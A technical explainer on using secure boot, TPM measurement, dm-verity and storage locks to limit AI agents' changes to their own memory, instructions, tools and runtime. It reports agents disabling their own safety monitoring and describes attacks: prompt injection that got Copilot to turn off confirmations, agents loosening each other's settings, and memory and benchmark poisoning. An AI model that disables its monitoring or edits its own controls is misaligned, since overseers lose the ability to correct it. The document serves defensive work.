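# Hardware-enforced limits on AI agents changing their own memory, code and tools

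## What an agent can change about itself, and what hardware can lock

An AI agent is a language model that an ordinary program runs in a loop, so that the model can use tools (to send email, run commands or edit files, for example) and work on a task for hours or days. The model retains nothing between calls, so each time the program loads files that contain the agent's memory and determine much of its behavior, and passes them to the model. Many agents can write to at least some of those files, so an agent can change its own future behavior. An outsider who steers the agent can also change its future behavior, usually through prompt injection, which means writing text that gets the agent to do what the outsider wants and putting it where the agent will read it, such as in an email or on a web page.

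Computers have long had ways to keep software fixed. Firmware, the built-in code that runs before the operating system, can block a modified system from starting. A security chip can withhold a key from a machine whose software has changed, and some storage accepts new records but prevents changes to old ones. Engineers designed these mechanisms mostly for program code, which changes when its maker ships an update. An agent's memory may change many times a day, and the agent itself is supposed to change it, so it is much less clear which parts of an agent the hardware can lock.

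### The parts of an agent

The runtime is the program that runs the loop. It loads the files, calls the model and carries out the tool calls. In *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents*, Chen, Denis and colleagues (2026) count a stored file as part of an agent's self-state if changing it can alter what the agent later decides, which tools it uses or what it knows. They divide self-state into memory, instructions and configuration. Memory ranges from lasting facts to the log of a single session. Instructions include the agent's persona, its rules and its guidance on when to use which tool. Configuration consists of the runtime's parameters and any schedule of recurring jobs. A file's name does not reliably show which category it belongs to. Chen and colleagues class stored assumptions about the user as instructions, though many people would call such a file memory.

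OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that people run on their own machines. Its *Agent workspace* describes a folder with one file of operating instructions, another for persona and tone, a long-term memory file and a log for each day. Settings and credentials are in a different folder. The instruction file also has a section on tools, but it is only guidance. Editing it neither adds nor removes a tool, so locking it would not freeze the agent's abilities.

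Keeping the settings in another folder does not protect them either. According to OpenClaw, the workspace is only the default directory, and tools can reach the rest of the machine unless the operator turns on sandboxing, which limits what a program can access.

An agent can nearly always write to its own memory, and it can often change its instructions too. NVIDIA's *Workspace Files* describes two editing methods for NemoClaw, the company's packaging of OpenClaw, and one is to ask the agent to update its own persona. Tools are frequently writable as well. The agents described in Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a university group's account of its always-on assistants, install the tools they need and fix the bugs they run into. OpenClaw's workspace can also hold skills, which are packaged instructions for particular jobs. A skill there takes precedence over a built-in one of the same name,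 so an agent that can write to that folder can replace a built-in skill without changing the installed program.

An agent can change its runtime's code if the account it runs under owns the program files. The same is true of the model's weights (the numbers that training produced) when the model runs locally, because the weights are also stored as files. When the model runs on another company's servers, the agent can't access the weights.

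These parts affect one another, so locking one of them may achieve less than it seems to. In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) rewrote an agent's self-description to make it brisk and decisive, let the agent build up memories under that description, and then restored the original text. A second model scored how strongly the brisk manner showed in five tasks. The score was 2.0 for an untouched agent, 7.0 after the rewrite and the new memories, and still 5.4 after the restoration. Five tasks and one model are thin evidence, and the memories came from users who rewarded speed, so the agent may simply have been following their stored preferences. The explanation hardly matters for designing a lock, because restoring the self-description did not return the agent's behaviour to its original state.

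### An assistant on a Linux server

The example used from here on is a small firm that keeps an assistant running day and night on a Linux server. The assistant answers support mail, looks up orders and restarts the web shop when it hangs. The firm is the operator, the party that runs the agent and may lawfully change it.

| Part | What it holds | Who changes it in ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Memory file | Notes from earlier work, such as which customers pay by invoice | The agent, many times a day |
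| Instruction file | The agent's role and rules, such as a ceiling on refunds | The operator, sometimes through the agent |
| Settings file | Which model to call, when to run, which actions need approval | The operator |
| List of tools | Mail, the order database, a command line | The operator, and the agent if it may install tools |
| Runtime | The program that runs the loop | Whoever installs updates |
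| Model | Weights on the provider's machines, which the runtime reaches over the network | The provider |

Suppose an attacker uses a malicious email to control the assistant for a minute. Any changes the attacker makes to the assistant's files can remain long after the email is gone. If the attacker adds one line to the memory file, the assistant may treat a stranger as a trusted customer for months. A change to the instruction file could raise the refund limit, and a change to the settings file could remove the human approval step that would have caught an improper refund.

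### What the hardware terms mean

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short number, the hash. Changing one letter of the file changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same hash. Comparing a file's current hash with an earlier one therefore shows whether the file has changed.

A valid digital signature shows that the holder of a secret key approved a file. The holder computes the signature from the file's hash and the key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. An old release with a known flaw still has a valid signature, so checking the signature doesn't establish that a file is the latest version.

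Every check is done by some component, and an attacker could alter that component too. Adding another check for each component can't go on forever, so all the checks must ultimately rest on a root of trust, which is a small piece of hardware or unchangeable code. *Roots of Trust* (2016), from the US standards agency NIST, explains that designers build many of these in hardware so that malware cannot tamper with them.

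Secure boot is a start-up in which each stage refuses to run the next unless its signature is valid. On PCs and servers the firmware keeps one list of certificates and hashes that it accepts and another of those it refuses. According to NSA's *Guidance for Managing UEFI Secure Boot* (2025), from the US signals intelligence agency, the firmware also rejects any change to those lists that lacks a trusted signature. (UEFI is the standard that such firmware follows.)

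In measured boot, each stage computes a hash of the next and records it before handing over control, but it doesn't block anything from running. In Trusted Firmware-A's *Measured Boot Design* for Arm processors, the only way to change the record is to hash a new measurement together with what is already there, so software that starts later can add to the record but cannot erase earlier measurements.

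A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) often stores that record. Microsoft's *Trusted Platform Module Technology Overview* describes the TPM as a tamper-resistant chip that creates keys, stores them and limits their use. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues note in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* that a TPM collects no measurements itself, so another component must supply them. If nothing on the firm's server measures the instruction file, the TPM holds no information about it.

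Attestation is a statement, signed by hardware, of what software was loaded. A remote party compares the measurements in it with the values it expects, then decides how far to trust the machine. The Trusted Computing Group, the industry body that publishes the TPM specification, stresses in *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) that the checker must have some privilege to grant or withhold, because results left in an unread log do nothing for security. People in AI governance also use the word for paperwork that no chip signs. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, for example, applies it to documents that record the approved use of a model.

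A trusted execution environment, or TEE, is a virtual machine or part of a processor designed so that the rest of the computer cannot read or alter it. The processor encrypts the TEE's memory with keys that are meant to be inaccessible to all software, however privileged. In its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, judges the technology not secure enough against a hostile administrator who mounts targeted attacks.

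Write-once storage accepts new records but lets no one change or erase old ones. *Locking objects with Object Lock*, from Amazon's cloud division AWS, describes a version of this called "compliance mode", in which even the account's most powerful user cannot delete or overwrite a locked file before the lock expires, except by deleting the whole account. But anyone with ordinary write permission can still add a newer version of the file. If the firm kept its instruction file there and the runtime always loaded the newest version, the lock would preserve the original while the assistant followed the replacement.

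### Three strengths of lock

The weakest kind of lock, a program lock, is a rule inside the agent's own program. Before the runtime carries out a tool call, it checks the call against a list and blocks it if it is forbidden. The check adds little overhead, and the rule can be precise because the runtime has access to the whole call. But the rule works only while the runtime and its settings are intact, and the check happens before the command runs, when its effects may be hard to foresee.

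A kernel lock is enforced by the core of the operating system, which controls every file and network access, so it also applies to any other programs the agent starts. The command sandbox in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, works this way on Linux and macOS, and by default it lets commands write only inside the current working directory. *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, 2025) describes a similar design in OpenAI's coding agent, where the kernel's own file and system-call controls enforce the limits. The weakness of a kernel lock is that anyone with access to the administrator account, called root on Linux, can rewrite the policy, including an agent that gains that access.

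A hardware lock is a rule in hardware or firmware that even the machine's administrator cannot lift from software. On the firm's server, with secure boot on, someone with root can put a modified kernel on the disk, but the firmware will not start it without an acceptable signature or hash. A person at the keyboard could still get around the lock through the firmware's own menu, which NSA's guidance says to enter during start-up to repair a faulty set-up. Amazon's compliance mode is a borderline case. The rule runs as software on Amazon's machines, but root on the firm's server cannot override it, so for the assistant it works like a hardware lock.

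Most agent products today use program locks and kernel locks. There appears to be no survey across products, but the two coding agents above are among the better documented, and both fit. They also show why self-state is awkward for a kernel lock to protect. The lock typically allows writes inside a working folder, so an assistant can change its memory and instructions if they sit there. Anthropic tells users who sandbox the whole of Claude Code to leave its configuration paths writable. Codex is stricter. OpenAI keeps the default sandbox mode and approval policy in a local settings file, and Codex documentation hosted on Mintlify lists the .codex settings folder as read-only for commands, even inside a directory where they can otherwise write.

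Hardware is best at protecting things that should stay the same between updates: the firmware, the kernel and, with more work, the runtime. Someone can compute the correct hash or signature for these in advance, but not for a memory file whose future contents are unknown. Controls in the operating system also have trouble with files that must change. Chen and colleagues found that the file-level controls they tested either left some way around them or blocked the agent's legitimate updates too.

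### Four questions to ask of any lock

It is tempting to treat the three strengths as a ranking and stop there. A comparison of Claude Code's controls by the University of Vermont shows why that would be a mistake. The program lock covers every tool, and users cannot undo a prohibition that their organisation has set. The kernel lock holds whatever a command does, but it leaves out the built-in tool for reading files, and users can widen the read access it allows. The stronger mechanism covers less and is easier for a user to loosen. So these questions need separate answers:

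1. What does it cover? The answer should name files and also operations. A rule against overwriting the instruction file is little help if an attacker can make the file unreadable and the runtime then starts without it.

2. What enforces it? The answer should be a specific component, and someone should confirm that it is switched on. NSA cautions that administrators may take disk encryption or TPM attestation as a sign that secure boot is active, when either can run without it.

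3. Who can open it? Besides compliance mode, AWS offers a "governance mode" that users with a special permission can override. Amazon's web console requests the override by default, so for those users an ordinary deletion simply succeeds.

4. How would anyone notice that it failed? Machines that the BlackLotus malware had infected went on reporting that secure boot was active and enforcing, according to NSA, after the later stages of start-up had lost access to the lists they were meant to check.

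## Deciding whose changes the lock must stop

In security, a threat model describes the attackers a system should resist and what each of them can reach. An operator needs one before choosing a lock, because a lock that stops one attacker may not stop another. A good threat model also states what it leaves out. *AgentKernel* (2026), a design for a control layer around agents, counts prompt injection, poisoned memory, stolen credentials and malicious add-ons among the attacks to resist. But it assumes the attacker has no kernel-level privilege and cannot bypass the three interfaces through which the agent reaches its model, tools and storage. The firm could install such a layer on its server and still have no protection against a hostile administrator.

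Unwanted changes to an agent can come from an outsider using prompt injection, the agent itself during a task, another agent on the same machine, the operator or an administrator of the host, someone with physical access to the machine, or a supplier of code or tools. A single attack can involve more than one of these.

### An outsider using prompt injection

This attacker needs no account on the machine, because the agent's own tools make the change.

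In mid-2025 GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant in Microsoft's editor VS Code, could write files in the project folder without asking the user, including a settings file where one setting turned off every confirmation prompt. In Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot*, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that text planted in a source file or web page could get Copilot to change that setting and then run commands on the developer's computer without approval. The setting was experimental, but ordinary installations included it, and the attack worked on Windows, macOS and Linux.

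The flaw's public identifier is CVE-2025-53773. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-53773* (2025), from Spain's cybersecurity institute, rates its severity 7.8 out of 10. Rehberger reported it on 29 June 2025, and Microsoft, which was already tracking the problem, fixed it in its August updates. GCVE's *CVE-2025-53773* (2025), a vulnerability database entry, dates the public disclosure to 12 August and lists the affected versions of Visual Studio 2022 as 17.14.0 up to, but not including, 17.14.12.

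GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* explains that users could review and undo Copilot's edits only after the editor had written them to disk. A GitHub researcher used this to alter a different settings file, and the editor started a program of the researcher's choosing before the user had time to review the edit. GitHub says that VS Code then stopped the agent from editing files outside the workspace, and that a mandatory confirmation for edits to sensitive files was coming. Both are program locks. According to VS Code's current security guidance, the confirmation does not guarantee protection against changes made by commands or other tools, and automatic approval modes can bypass it.

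The US non-profit MITRE lists this kind of attack in ATLAS, its catalogue of attacks on AI systems, as technique AML.T0081, *Modify AI Agent Configuration*. The technique covers changes to the system prompt, knowledge sources, tool settings and security controls. Such a change outlasts the agent that made it and affects every other agent that shares the same configuration file. Attacks on memory come under a separate technique, *AI Agent Context Poisoning*. D3FEND, MITRE's companion catalogue of defences, lists both techniques but has not yet defined the digital artifacts that would link them to particular defences.

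It also makes sense to choose locks for settings and memory separately. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) observes that writing to a file the runtime loads automatically amounts to scheduling a future read of whatever was written. For files that fix an agent's identity, policy or core rules, it proposes allowing changes only through a signed administrative update and giving the agent no write access while it runs. A kernel lock can enforce this, and a storage lock that root cannot lift can keep enforcing it after an attacker has taken over the machine.

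For long-term memory, the same paper has the agent write entries to a candidate store, and a separate check promotes some of them to the trusted store that the runtime loads. The check rejects commands, tool permissions and free-form instructions about the future, so it would stop an entry telling the firm's assistant to skip approvals. It would probably still pass a false but ordinary-looking note that a certain customer pays by invoice, because it checks an entry's form rather than its accuracy.

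### The trouble with permission

Engineers built hardware locks to stop parties who lack permission. Secure boot checks for an accepted signature, and a TPM checks for the expected measurements. In both cases, the attacker lacks what the legitimate party has.

An agent hijacked by prompt injection is still the same program, running under the same account with the tools and credentials the operator gave it for its work. When the firm's assistant adds a line to its memory file, the kernel checks which account is writing and to which file, but not whether the line originated with the firm or with a stranger's email. Measurements taken at start-up don't contain that information either. Chen and colleagues derive formally what an operating system would have to decide to prevent writes that originate with an outsider. A misguided agent that nobody has attacked also acts with the access its operator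 gave it.

So a hardware lock can enforce a limit on the agent only after someone has decided to withhold the permission. If the firm removes the assistant's write access to the settings file, hardware can make that decision hard to reverse. Where the assistant needs write access, as it does for memory, the storage will accept the attacker's line along with all the others.

While the assistant stays inside an unprivileged account, an ordinary file permission would also keep it out of the settings file, and hardware is redundant. The case for hardware depends on how likely the agent, or somebody steering it, is to become root. The firm's assistant restarts the web shop when it hangs, and a hurried administrator could easily have given it root to do this. The assistant could then undo every kernel lock on the server. The simpler remedy, which should come first, is an ordinary account that may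 run one restart command. Hardware protects against the agent finding a way out of that account.

### The agent itself, in the course of a task

An agent sometimes changes a file because the file is blocking its task. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring after treating routine coding instructions as permission to do so, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

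These changes can happen without malicious text, so a filter that scans the assistant's incoming mail won't catch them. Only a limit on what the agent can change, regardless of its reason, will help.

The change may also be too gradual for anyone to notice a decisive moment. Tallam calls this compositional drift, in which each update is reasonable on its own but together they produce behaviour that nobody authorised. Tallam scores each part of an agent by multiplying how often it changes by how strongly it affects behaviour and by how hard it is to reverse, then dividing by how visible the change is. An agent's self-description scores 0.02 because people can read it and restore it easily. Memory scores 0.61, and model weights that the agent can retrain score 0.90. Tallam chose the inputs by judgement, so the scores are illustrations rather than measurements. The order is plausible, though,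 because an administrator can review a one-page instruction file in minutes but would struggle to predict how a year of notes will affect the assistant's decisions.

Some operators want the agent to rewrite itself. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that starts with one simple coding agent and keeps an archive of its descendants. In each round, the system picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring. The parent examines its test logs, proposes a new feature and edits its own code to add it. The system then tests the new agent and archives it if it can still edit code.

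After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repair problems, compared with 20% for the original. In a comparison run, the researchers kept the agent that did the modifying fixed, and the gains tapered off quickly. So locking that agent would have noticeably reduced performance.

Even in this system, the model's weights did not change, and the agents could not edit the outer program that chose parents and maintained the archive. Everything ran in sandboxes with time limits. Zhang and colleagues also suggest exploring a part that could evaluate and halt the rest of the system, and that the system could not modify. A hardware lock would suit such a part well, because the part would need to change only when the operator updates it.

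Later systems have made more of the agent editable. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes two of them. The Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by how productive a whole lineage of agents is, and Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its own supporting program, especially its tools, while working on a task. *Hyperagents* (2026) keeps the open-ended search of the Darwin Gödel Machine but makes the procedure that generates new agents part of the program the agent may edit.

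A blanket rule against self-modification would make all of these systems useless and stop the firm's assistant from learning anything about its customers. The firm needs a narrower rule that lets the assistant record which customers pay by invoice, but stops it from raising its own refund limit or removing the step where a person approves a refund.

### Another agent on the same machine

Stopping an agent from editing its own settings, an obvious repair after the Copilot flaw, does not protect the settings of other agents on the same computer. *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation* (Willison, 2025) reports Rehberger's finding, published that September, that coding agents such as Copilot and Claude Code can loosen each other's settings. An outsider uses prompt injection to make one agent remove the limits on another, which can then do the same for the first. Rehberger judged the attack practical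 with the tools and default settings of the time.

It works because each product's lock covers only that product's own files, while the operating system treats both agents as the same user. Their settings are also often in the same project folder, as Embrace The Red had already pointed out in the Copilot report. VS Code now tells users not to assume that a setting for one agent's runtime protects another. Because the Claude and Codex agents cannot enforce the controls that an organisation sets for Copilot, the editor disables those agents where the controls apply, unless an administrator makes an exception.

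To stop two agents from writing to each other's files, the natural choice is a kernel lock that gives each agent its own account. Separate virtual machines give a stronger boundary, and if the agents' owners also distrust the host, each agent can run in its own trusted execution environment (TEE).

*Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) describes the Trusted Agent Platform, which runs several agents in one TEE, a confidential virtual machine, and combines their measurements into one attested identity. A remote party can then check which agents are running together. But the virtual machine's boundary surrounds the whole group, so something inside it still has to keep the agents out of each other's files.

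### The operator, or an administrator of the host

The operator may lawfully change the agent, so the operator is a threat only from the point of view of someone else, such as a customer or a regulator, or of the organisation itself when one employee acts alone.

In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, kept bringing up South African racial politics on social media. Newsday (2025) reported that xAI blamed a change by an employee, which directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The change bypassed xAI's review process for Grok's prompt, according to the statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025). Grok's instructions needed protection from someone inside the company, and a lock that any single administrator can open does not provide it.

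An outsider who steals the operator's credentials gains the operator's power. NIST's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026), an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, records that OpenClaw before version 2026.1.29 took a server address from a link and sent its access token there without asking. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026), which rates the flaw 8.8 out of 10, explains that the victim only had to click a link or visit a malicious site. The attacker could then use the token to change the sandbox and tool policy settings and run commands on the victim's machine. Restricting OpenClaw to connections from its own computer did not prevent the attack, because the victim's browser made the outgoing connection.

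The token for everyday use of OpenClaw could also loosen its limits, even though nobody had misconfigured it. A thief who obtained the token could therefore do both. A storage lock would have helped if lifting it required a credential that the control page did not hold.

An outside party that doubts the operator has a harder problem, because the operator controls the software that produces the evidence. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) considers an operator who has told a regulator that an audited version of a model is running on certain hardware. The agent's logs may be complete and correctly signed, but the same software could have produced equally convincing logs if the operator had swapped the model or disabled a safety filter. The paper concludes that the proof has to come from hardware the operator cannot rewrite.

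Attestation can provide such proof for whatever it measures. It would expose a swapped runtime, but would reveal a change like the one to Grok only if the measured files included the instructions. *Who Governs the Machine?* adds that verified hardware is not enough to govern an agent, and that attestation must also address the agent's capabilities. ANSSI's doubts about confidential computing as a defence against hostile administrators also apply here. Even so, attestation deals with the operator more directly than the other mechanisms, because it lets someone other than the operator do the checking.

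### A person with the machine in hand

There appears to be no published case of anyone altering an AI agent's files through physical access, but the method is known from other computers. Someone can take the disk out of the firm's server, connect it to another machine, edit the memory file and put the disk back. The server's file permissions don't prevent this, because the kernel that enforces them isn't running.

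Hardware locks are well suited to stopping this attacker, who has no permission at all. The main one is sealing, which encrypts a secret so that the TPM releases it only when start-up measurements match the expected ones. If the firm encrypts the disk and seals the key, no other computer can read the files, and the server's own TPM will not release the key to an altered system.

Sealing protects a running server less, because the system already has the key. Someone may still be able to get around secure boot through the firmware's menu, and people with the right equipment have extracted secrets from security chips. How much these weaknesses matter depends on where the server is. Cleaners and burglars can reach one under a desk in the firm's office. If the firm rents a server in a data centre, the people with physical access are mostly the host's staff, and the firm has to count them as administrators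 too.

### A supplier of code or tools

A supplier gets permission when someone installs its product. MITRE's *AI Agent Tool Poisoning* describes attackers who compromise a harmless tool that an agent already uses, for instance by changing its description or adding hidden logic. *AgentKernel* covers malicious skills that declare narrow permissions and hide what else they do.

Attacks through suppliers have already caused large breaches in ordinary software. According to SANS Internet Storm Center (2026), attackers entered the development environment of the network company Cisco in spring 2026, using credentials stolen through a compromise of the security scanner Trivy. They copied more than 300 private code repositories.

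Cisco researchers had meanwhile found a way for a supplier to alter an agent's memory. Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026), an April interview with one of them, calls the method MemoryTrap. A user asked Claude Code to set up an unfamiliar project and approved the installation of its packages. Code in the project ran during the installation and rewrote the memory files of every project on the machine, along with the user's global settings. The changes survived new sessions and reboots. If the user had turned the memory feature off, the code turned it back on at the next launch.

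At that time, Claude Code loaded the first 200 lines of a memory file into its system prompt, the instructions a model receives before anything else, so the model gave those lines great weight. When the researchers asked the poisoned agent where to keep a secret key, it recommended putting the key directly into a source file that the user would share with others, and gave no warning.

Secure boot and attestation of the start-up software would not have detected the changes, because the installer modified only the user's own files. Anthropic's fix, in version 2.1.50, removed user memories from the system prompt, which reduced the influence of the memory files but did not restrict who could write to them.

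Anthropic also told Cisco that it treats the machine's user as fully trusted. Users may change settings and memories, and by extension so may any script that runs as the user. Anthropic holds users responsible for vetting the packages they install. This position is defensible, since a program running in a user's account has little means of protecting its files from other programs in that account. But it means that when the user approved an installation, the supplier's code also gained the right to rewrite the agent's memory. An operator who doesn't want that has to run installations under another account or keep the files where the user's account cannot change them.

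Signatures give limited protection against a supplier. They stop a third party from altering a package after its release, but if attackers control the supplier's signing process, the malicious version will also have a valid signature.

For agents that rewrite themselves, suppliers also include the people who write their tests. Such an agent keeps the changes that raise its score, so the tests influence what it becomes. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) examines attacks that contaminate self-modifying coding agents through poisoned benchmarks. The attacker needs no write access to the agent's code, because the agent makes the harmful edit itself and the system keeps it as an improvement. The unmodifiable evaluator that Zhang and colleagues suggest would not be enough unless someone had also vetted and locked the tests it uses.

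### Matching the sources to the mechanisms

The table below assumes boot checks and attestation cover the firmware, the kernel and the runtime, but not the files the agent writes in ordinary use. Storage locks cover settings and instructions. Key release means a TPM or a remote service hands over a key only to software with the expected measurements. The ratings for prompt injection and a neighbouring agent are for changes to settings and memory, as in the published cases. If either attacker got the agent's runtime rewritten instead, the second row's ratings for boot checks, attestation and key release would apply.

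| Source of the change | Boot checks | Storage locks | Attestation | Key release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider using prompt injection | Does not answer: the start-up software is unchanged | Partly answers: covers settings and instructions but not memory | Does not answer: the measurements still match | Does not answer: the agent already has its keys |
| The agent itself | Partly answers: blocks a rewritten runtime at the next start | Partly answers: covers settings and instructions but not memory | Partly answers: reveals a rewritten runtime once it has loaded | Partly answers: withholds keys from a rewritten runtime |
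| Another agent on the machine | Does not answer: the start-up software is unchanged | Partly answers: covers settings and instructions but not memory | Does not answer: the measurements still match | Partly answers: helps if each agent's files have their own key |
| Operator or host administrator | Partly answers: fails if the same person controls the signing key | Partly answers: holds if someone else controls the lock | Answers: shows an outside checker that the runtime has changed | Partly answers: works if an outside party holds the key |
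| Person with the machine in hand | Partly answers: the firmware's menu may allow them to switch it off | Partly answers: protects copies stored elsewhere | Partly answers: reveals altered start-up code but not an edited memory file | Answers: the disk stays unreadable unless the chip itself fails |
| Supplier of code or tools | Partly answers: rejects code altered after signing but accepts a malicious signed release | Partly answers: stops an installer from overwriting locked files | Partly answers: identifies the version but not whether it is safe | Does not answer: an approved release receives the key |

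## Fixing the code that runs the agent: secure boot, measured boot and read-only system images

On an ordinary Linux server, secure boot stops checking code at the kernel or soon after it, and the runtime starts several steps later. In between, the server starts system services and loads the runtime's language interpreter and many libraries. To lock the runtime, the firm has to extend the boot checks through these steps to the runtime itself.

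The lower stages matter most because each stage controls everything that starts after it. NIST (2022) describes the physical platform as the first layer of security, which lets people trust the controls above it. If someone has altered the firm's kernel, the kernel can give the runtime a false copy of the instruction file that no check inside the runtime would detect.

### From power-on to the kernel

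When the server powers on, the processor first runs code from read-only memory (ROM) or a protected area of flash memory. No earlier code can check it, so it serves as the root of trust. In the start-up sequence that NSA describes, this first phase prepares basic hardware, and secure boot begins checking programs in the second phase. The firmware first checks each program against a deny list and blocks any match, even if the program's signature is otherwise acceptable. It then checks the allow list and runs only programs that match it.

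The firmware checks the bootloader, the program that loads the operating system, and the bootloader must then check the kernel. On Linux, a small program called shim usually runs first. Shim carries a signature that the factory settings accept, and it adds its own allow and deny lists, where Linux distributors put their certificates. The distributors can then sign new kernels without involving Microsoft or the hardware maker.

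The factory settings accept a lot of software because they have to let most mainstream operating systems start. An attacker with root on the firm's server could not start a home-made kernel, but could probably install another distributor's genuine one. The firm can narrow the lists, though NSA says this can be difficult to configure and maintain. It should also turn off any fast start-up mode, in which the firmware may skip checking programs that it uses often or that have not changed. This adds seconds to each start, which matters little on a server that restarts once a month.

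Linux can also start a new kernel without going back through the firmware. *IMA and EVM Concepts* mentions this soft restart, known as kexec, in its documentation of the Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA), the part of Linux that measures and checks files. A soft restart doesn't use the firmware's lists, so the running kernel has to check its replacement, and the administrator should confirm that a rule requires this check.

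### How the TPM records each stage

Measured boot uses the TPM's platform configuration registers, or PCRs. Osborn and Challener (2013) explain that software cannot set a PCR directly. It can only send the chip a hash, which the chip combines with the register's present value:

PCR_new = H(PCR_old ‖ H(component))

H is the hash function and ‖ joins two values end to end. Suppose the server measures its bootloader, kernel and start-up image (a small set of files that the kernel needs before it can use the disk) into one register. The table compares a normal start with one in which an attacker has changed only the kernel.

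| Component measured | Normal start | Start with a changed kernel |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | P0 = 0 | P0 = 0 |
| Bootloader | P1 = H(P0 ‖ H(bootloader)) | P1, as before |
| Kernel | P2 = H(P1 ‖ H(kernel)) | Q2 = H(P1 ‖ H(changed kernel)) |
| Start-up image | P3 = H(P2 ‖ H(image)) | Q3 = H(Q2 ‖ H(image)) |

The start-up image is the same in both columns, but the final values differ because Q3 was calculated from Q2. The changed kernel runs the machine and can send the TPM any number. To hide the change, it would need a number X for which H(Q3 ‖ X) equals P3. With SHA-256, a common hash function with 256-bit results, the best known method is to try about 2^256 numbers. Sending the genuine kernel's hash doesn't help either, because the register's value would then depend on the hashes of both kernels.

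The bootloader measures the kernel before starting it, so the measurement of a changed kernel is already in the register when that kernel runs its first instruction. A full restart clears the register, but the firmware then measures everything again. A soft restart through kexec leaves the old measurements in place.

Measured boot fails if an attacker changes the first code that runs, because that code could send the TPM the hash of the genuine firmware. Every later measurement depends on this code, which is why the Trusted Computing Group's *TCG PC Client Platform Firmware Profile Specification* (2023) has a separate section on the "static root of trust for measurement".

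The specification also assigns the registers to different parts of start-up. TianoCore's *TCG Trusted Boot Chain in EDK II* summarizes the assignments, with PCR 0 covering the firmware, PCR 4 the boot manager and PCR 7 the secure boot policy. Nobody can work out the components from a register's final value, so the machine also keeps a log of its measurements. A checker recomputes the value from the log and compares it with the register's value.

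### Blocking or recording

Secure boot works without anyone monitoring it, so it suits a small firm, which may have no second machine to check the first and nobody on duty to read the results of the check.

Measured boot identifies the software more exactly, though. Secure boot accepts any program with an acceptable signature, which can include both this week's kernel and last year's, but the TPM's registers distinguish the two. Secure boot also cannot prove its own state to an outside party. The TPM can help, because PCR 7 covers the platform key and the lists that secure boot uses.

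Because the final value must match exactly and every kernel update changes it, someone has to work out the new value in advance or a healthy server will fail the check. The Trusted Computing Group describes an extreme case in AI data centres, where one wrong result can lead to hardware worth millions being condemned. It also points out that a software hash means little until someone links it to evidence about the software, such as an audit of the code. If the firm records the values of the system it is running today and treats them as correct, it may be approving a system that someone has already altered.

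A server is easier to repair after a failed measurement because it still runs, and the firm can decide whether to send an alert or withhold a key. When secure boot blocks the kernel, the assistant stays down until someone fixes the machine, possibly in person. The firm should probably use both methods, because they check the same components without interfering with each other.

### A read-only image for everything above the kernel

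The runtime, its interpreter and its libraries may contain thousands of files. The firm can put them all in one disk image and protect it with dm-verity, a Linux kernel feature that makes a volume read-only and verifies its contents.

Hashing the whole image at every start would be slow, so dm-verity uses a tree of hashes. The Linux kernel documentation's *dm-verity* page gives an example with 32,768 blocks of 4,096 bytes, or 128 MiB. A SHA-256 hash takes 32 bytes, so 128 of them fit in a block, and the hashes of all the data fill 256 blocks. The hashes of those 256 blocks fill two more. The hashes of these two go into a single block at the top, whose hash is the root hash. The whole tree takes 259 blocks, less than 1% of the size of the image.

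When the server reads a block of the runtime, the kernel hashes it and compares the result with the hash stored one level up. It then checks the block that holds that hash in the same way, and continues up to the root. This takes four comparisons in the example, and fewer when the kernel has recently checked the upper blocks. An attacker who changes one byte of the runtime on disk would also have to change a hash at every level, which would change the root hash.

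So the root hash has to come from something the server has already verified. The bootloader can pass it to the kernel as part of a verified command line, or the kernel can check a signature on it using a key it already trusts. Either way, the chain of verification runs from the first firmware code to every block of the runtime.

By default, reading a changed block fails. An operator can have the server restart or halt instead, or let it log the problem and continue with the corrupted data, which gives up the protection. Another option saves processing time by checking each data block only the first time the server reads it, but according to the Linux kernel documentation, it detects only changes made while the volume was offline. A hijacked agent would make its changes while the server is running, so the firm should leave this option off.

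Even with dm-verity fully enforced, an attacker with root could copy the runtime to a writable folder, edit the copy and run it. To prevent this, the kernel has to restrict where programs may run from. The Linux kernel documentation's *Integrity Policy Enforcement (IPE)* describes a kernel module that can allow programs to run only from a volume with a validly signed root hash. An administrator cannot load a more permissive policy without a signature from a trusted key. However, a sufficiently privileged administrator can switch IPE to logging violations without blocking them while the server runs. To stop an agent that has gained root from doing this, the operator has to remove the privilege that the switch requires.

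### Checking files one at a time

A single image suits software that the firm replaces all at once. Linux can also check individual files on a writable disk with IMA or fs-verity, which builds a hash tree for each file it protects.

IMA has separate functions for recording and blocking. Its measurement function hashes files as programs open them and extends PCR 10. The first entry is a hash of PCRs 0 to 9, which ties the new record to the start-up. Its appraisal function, which works without a TPM, checks a file against a signature or stored hash and denies access if the check fails.

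According to the Linux kernel documentation, fs-verity by itself detects only accidental damage to files. Something else, such as IMA, IPE or a trusted program that loads the file, has to check that the file's hash is the right one. The loader also has to reject files that fs-verity doesn't protect, because anyone who can write to the folder can delete a protected file and put an unprotected one in its place.

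| Check | When Linux checks | What happens when the agent writes to the file |
|---|---|---|
| dm-verity | As it reads each block from disk | The write fails |
| fs-verity | As it reads each block from disk | The write fails, but the agent may be able to replace the file |
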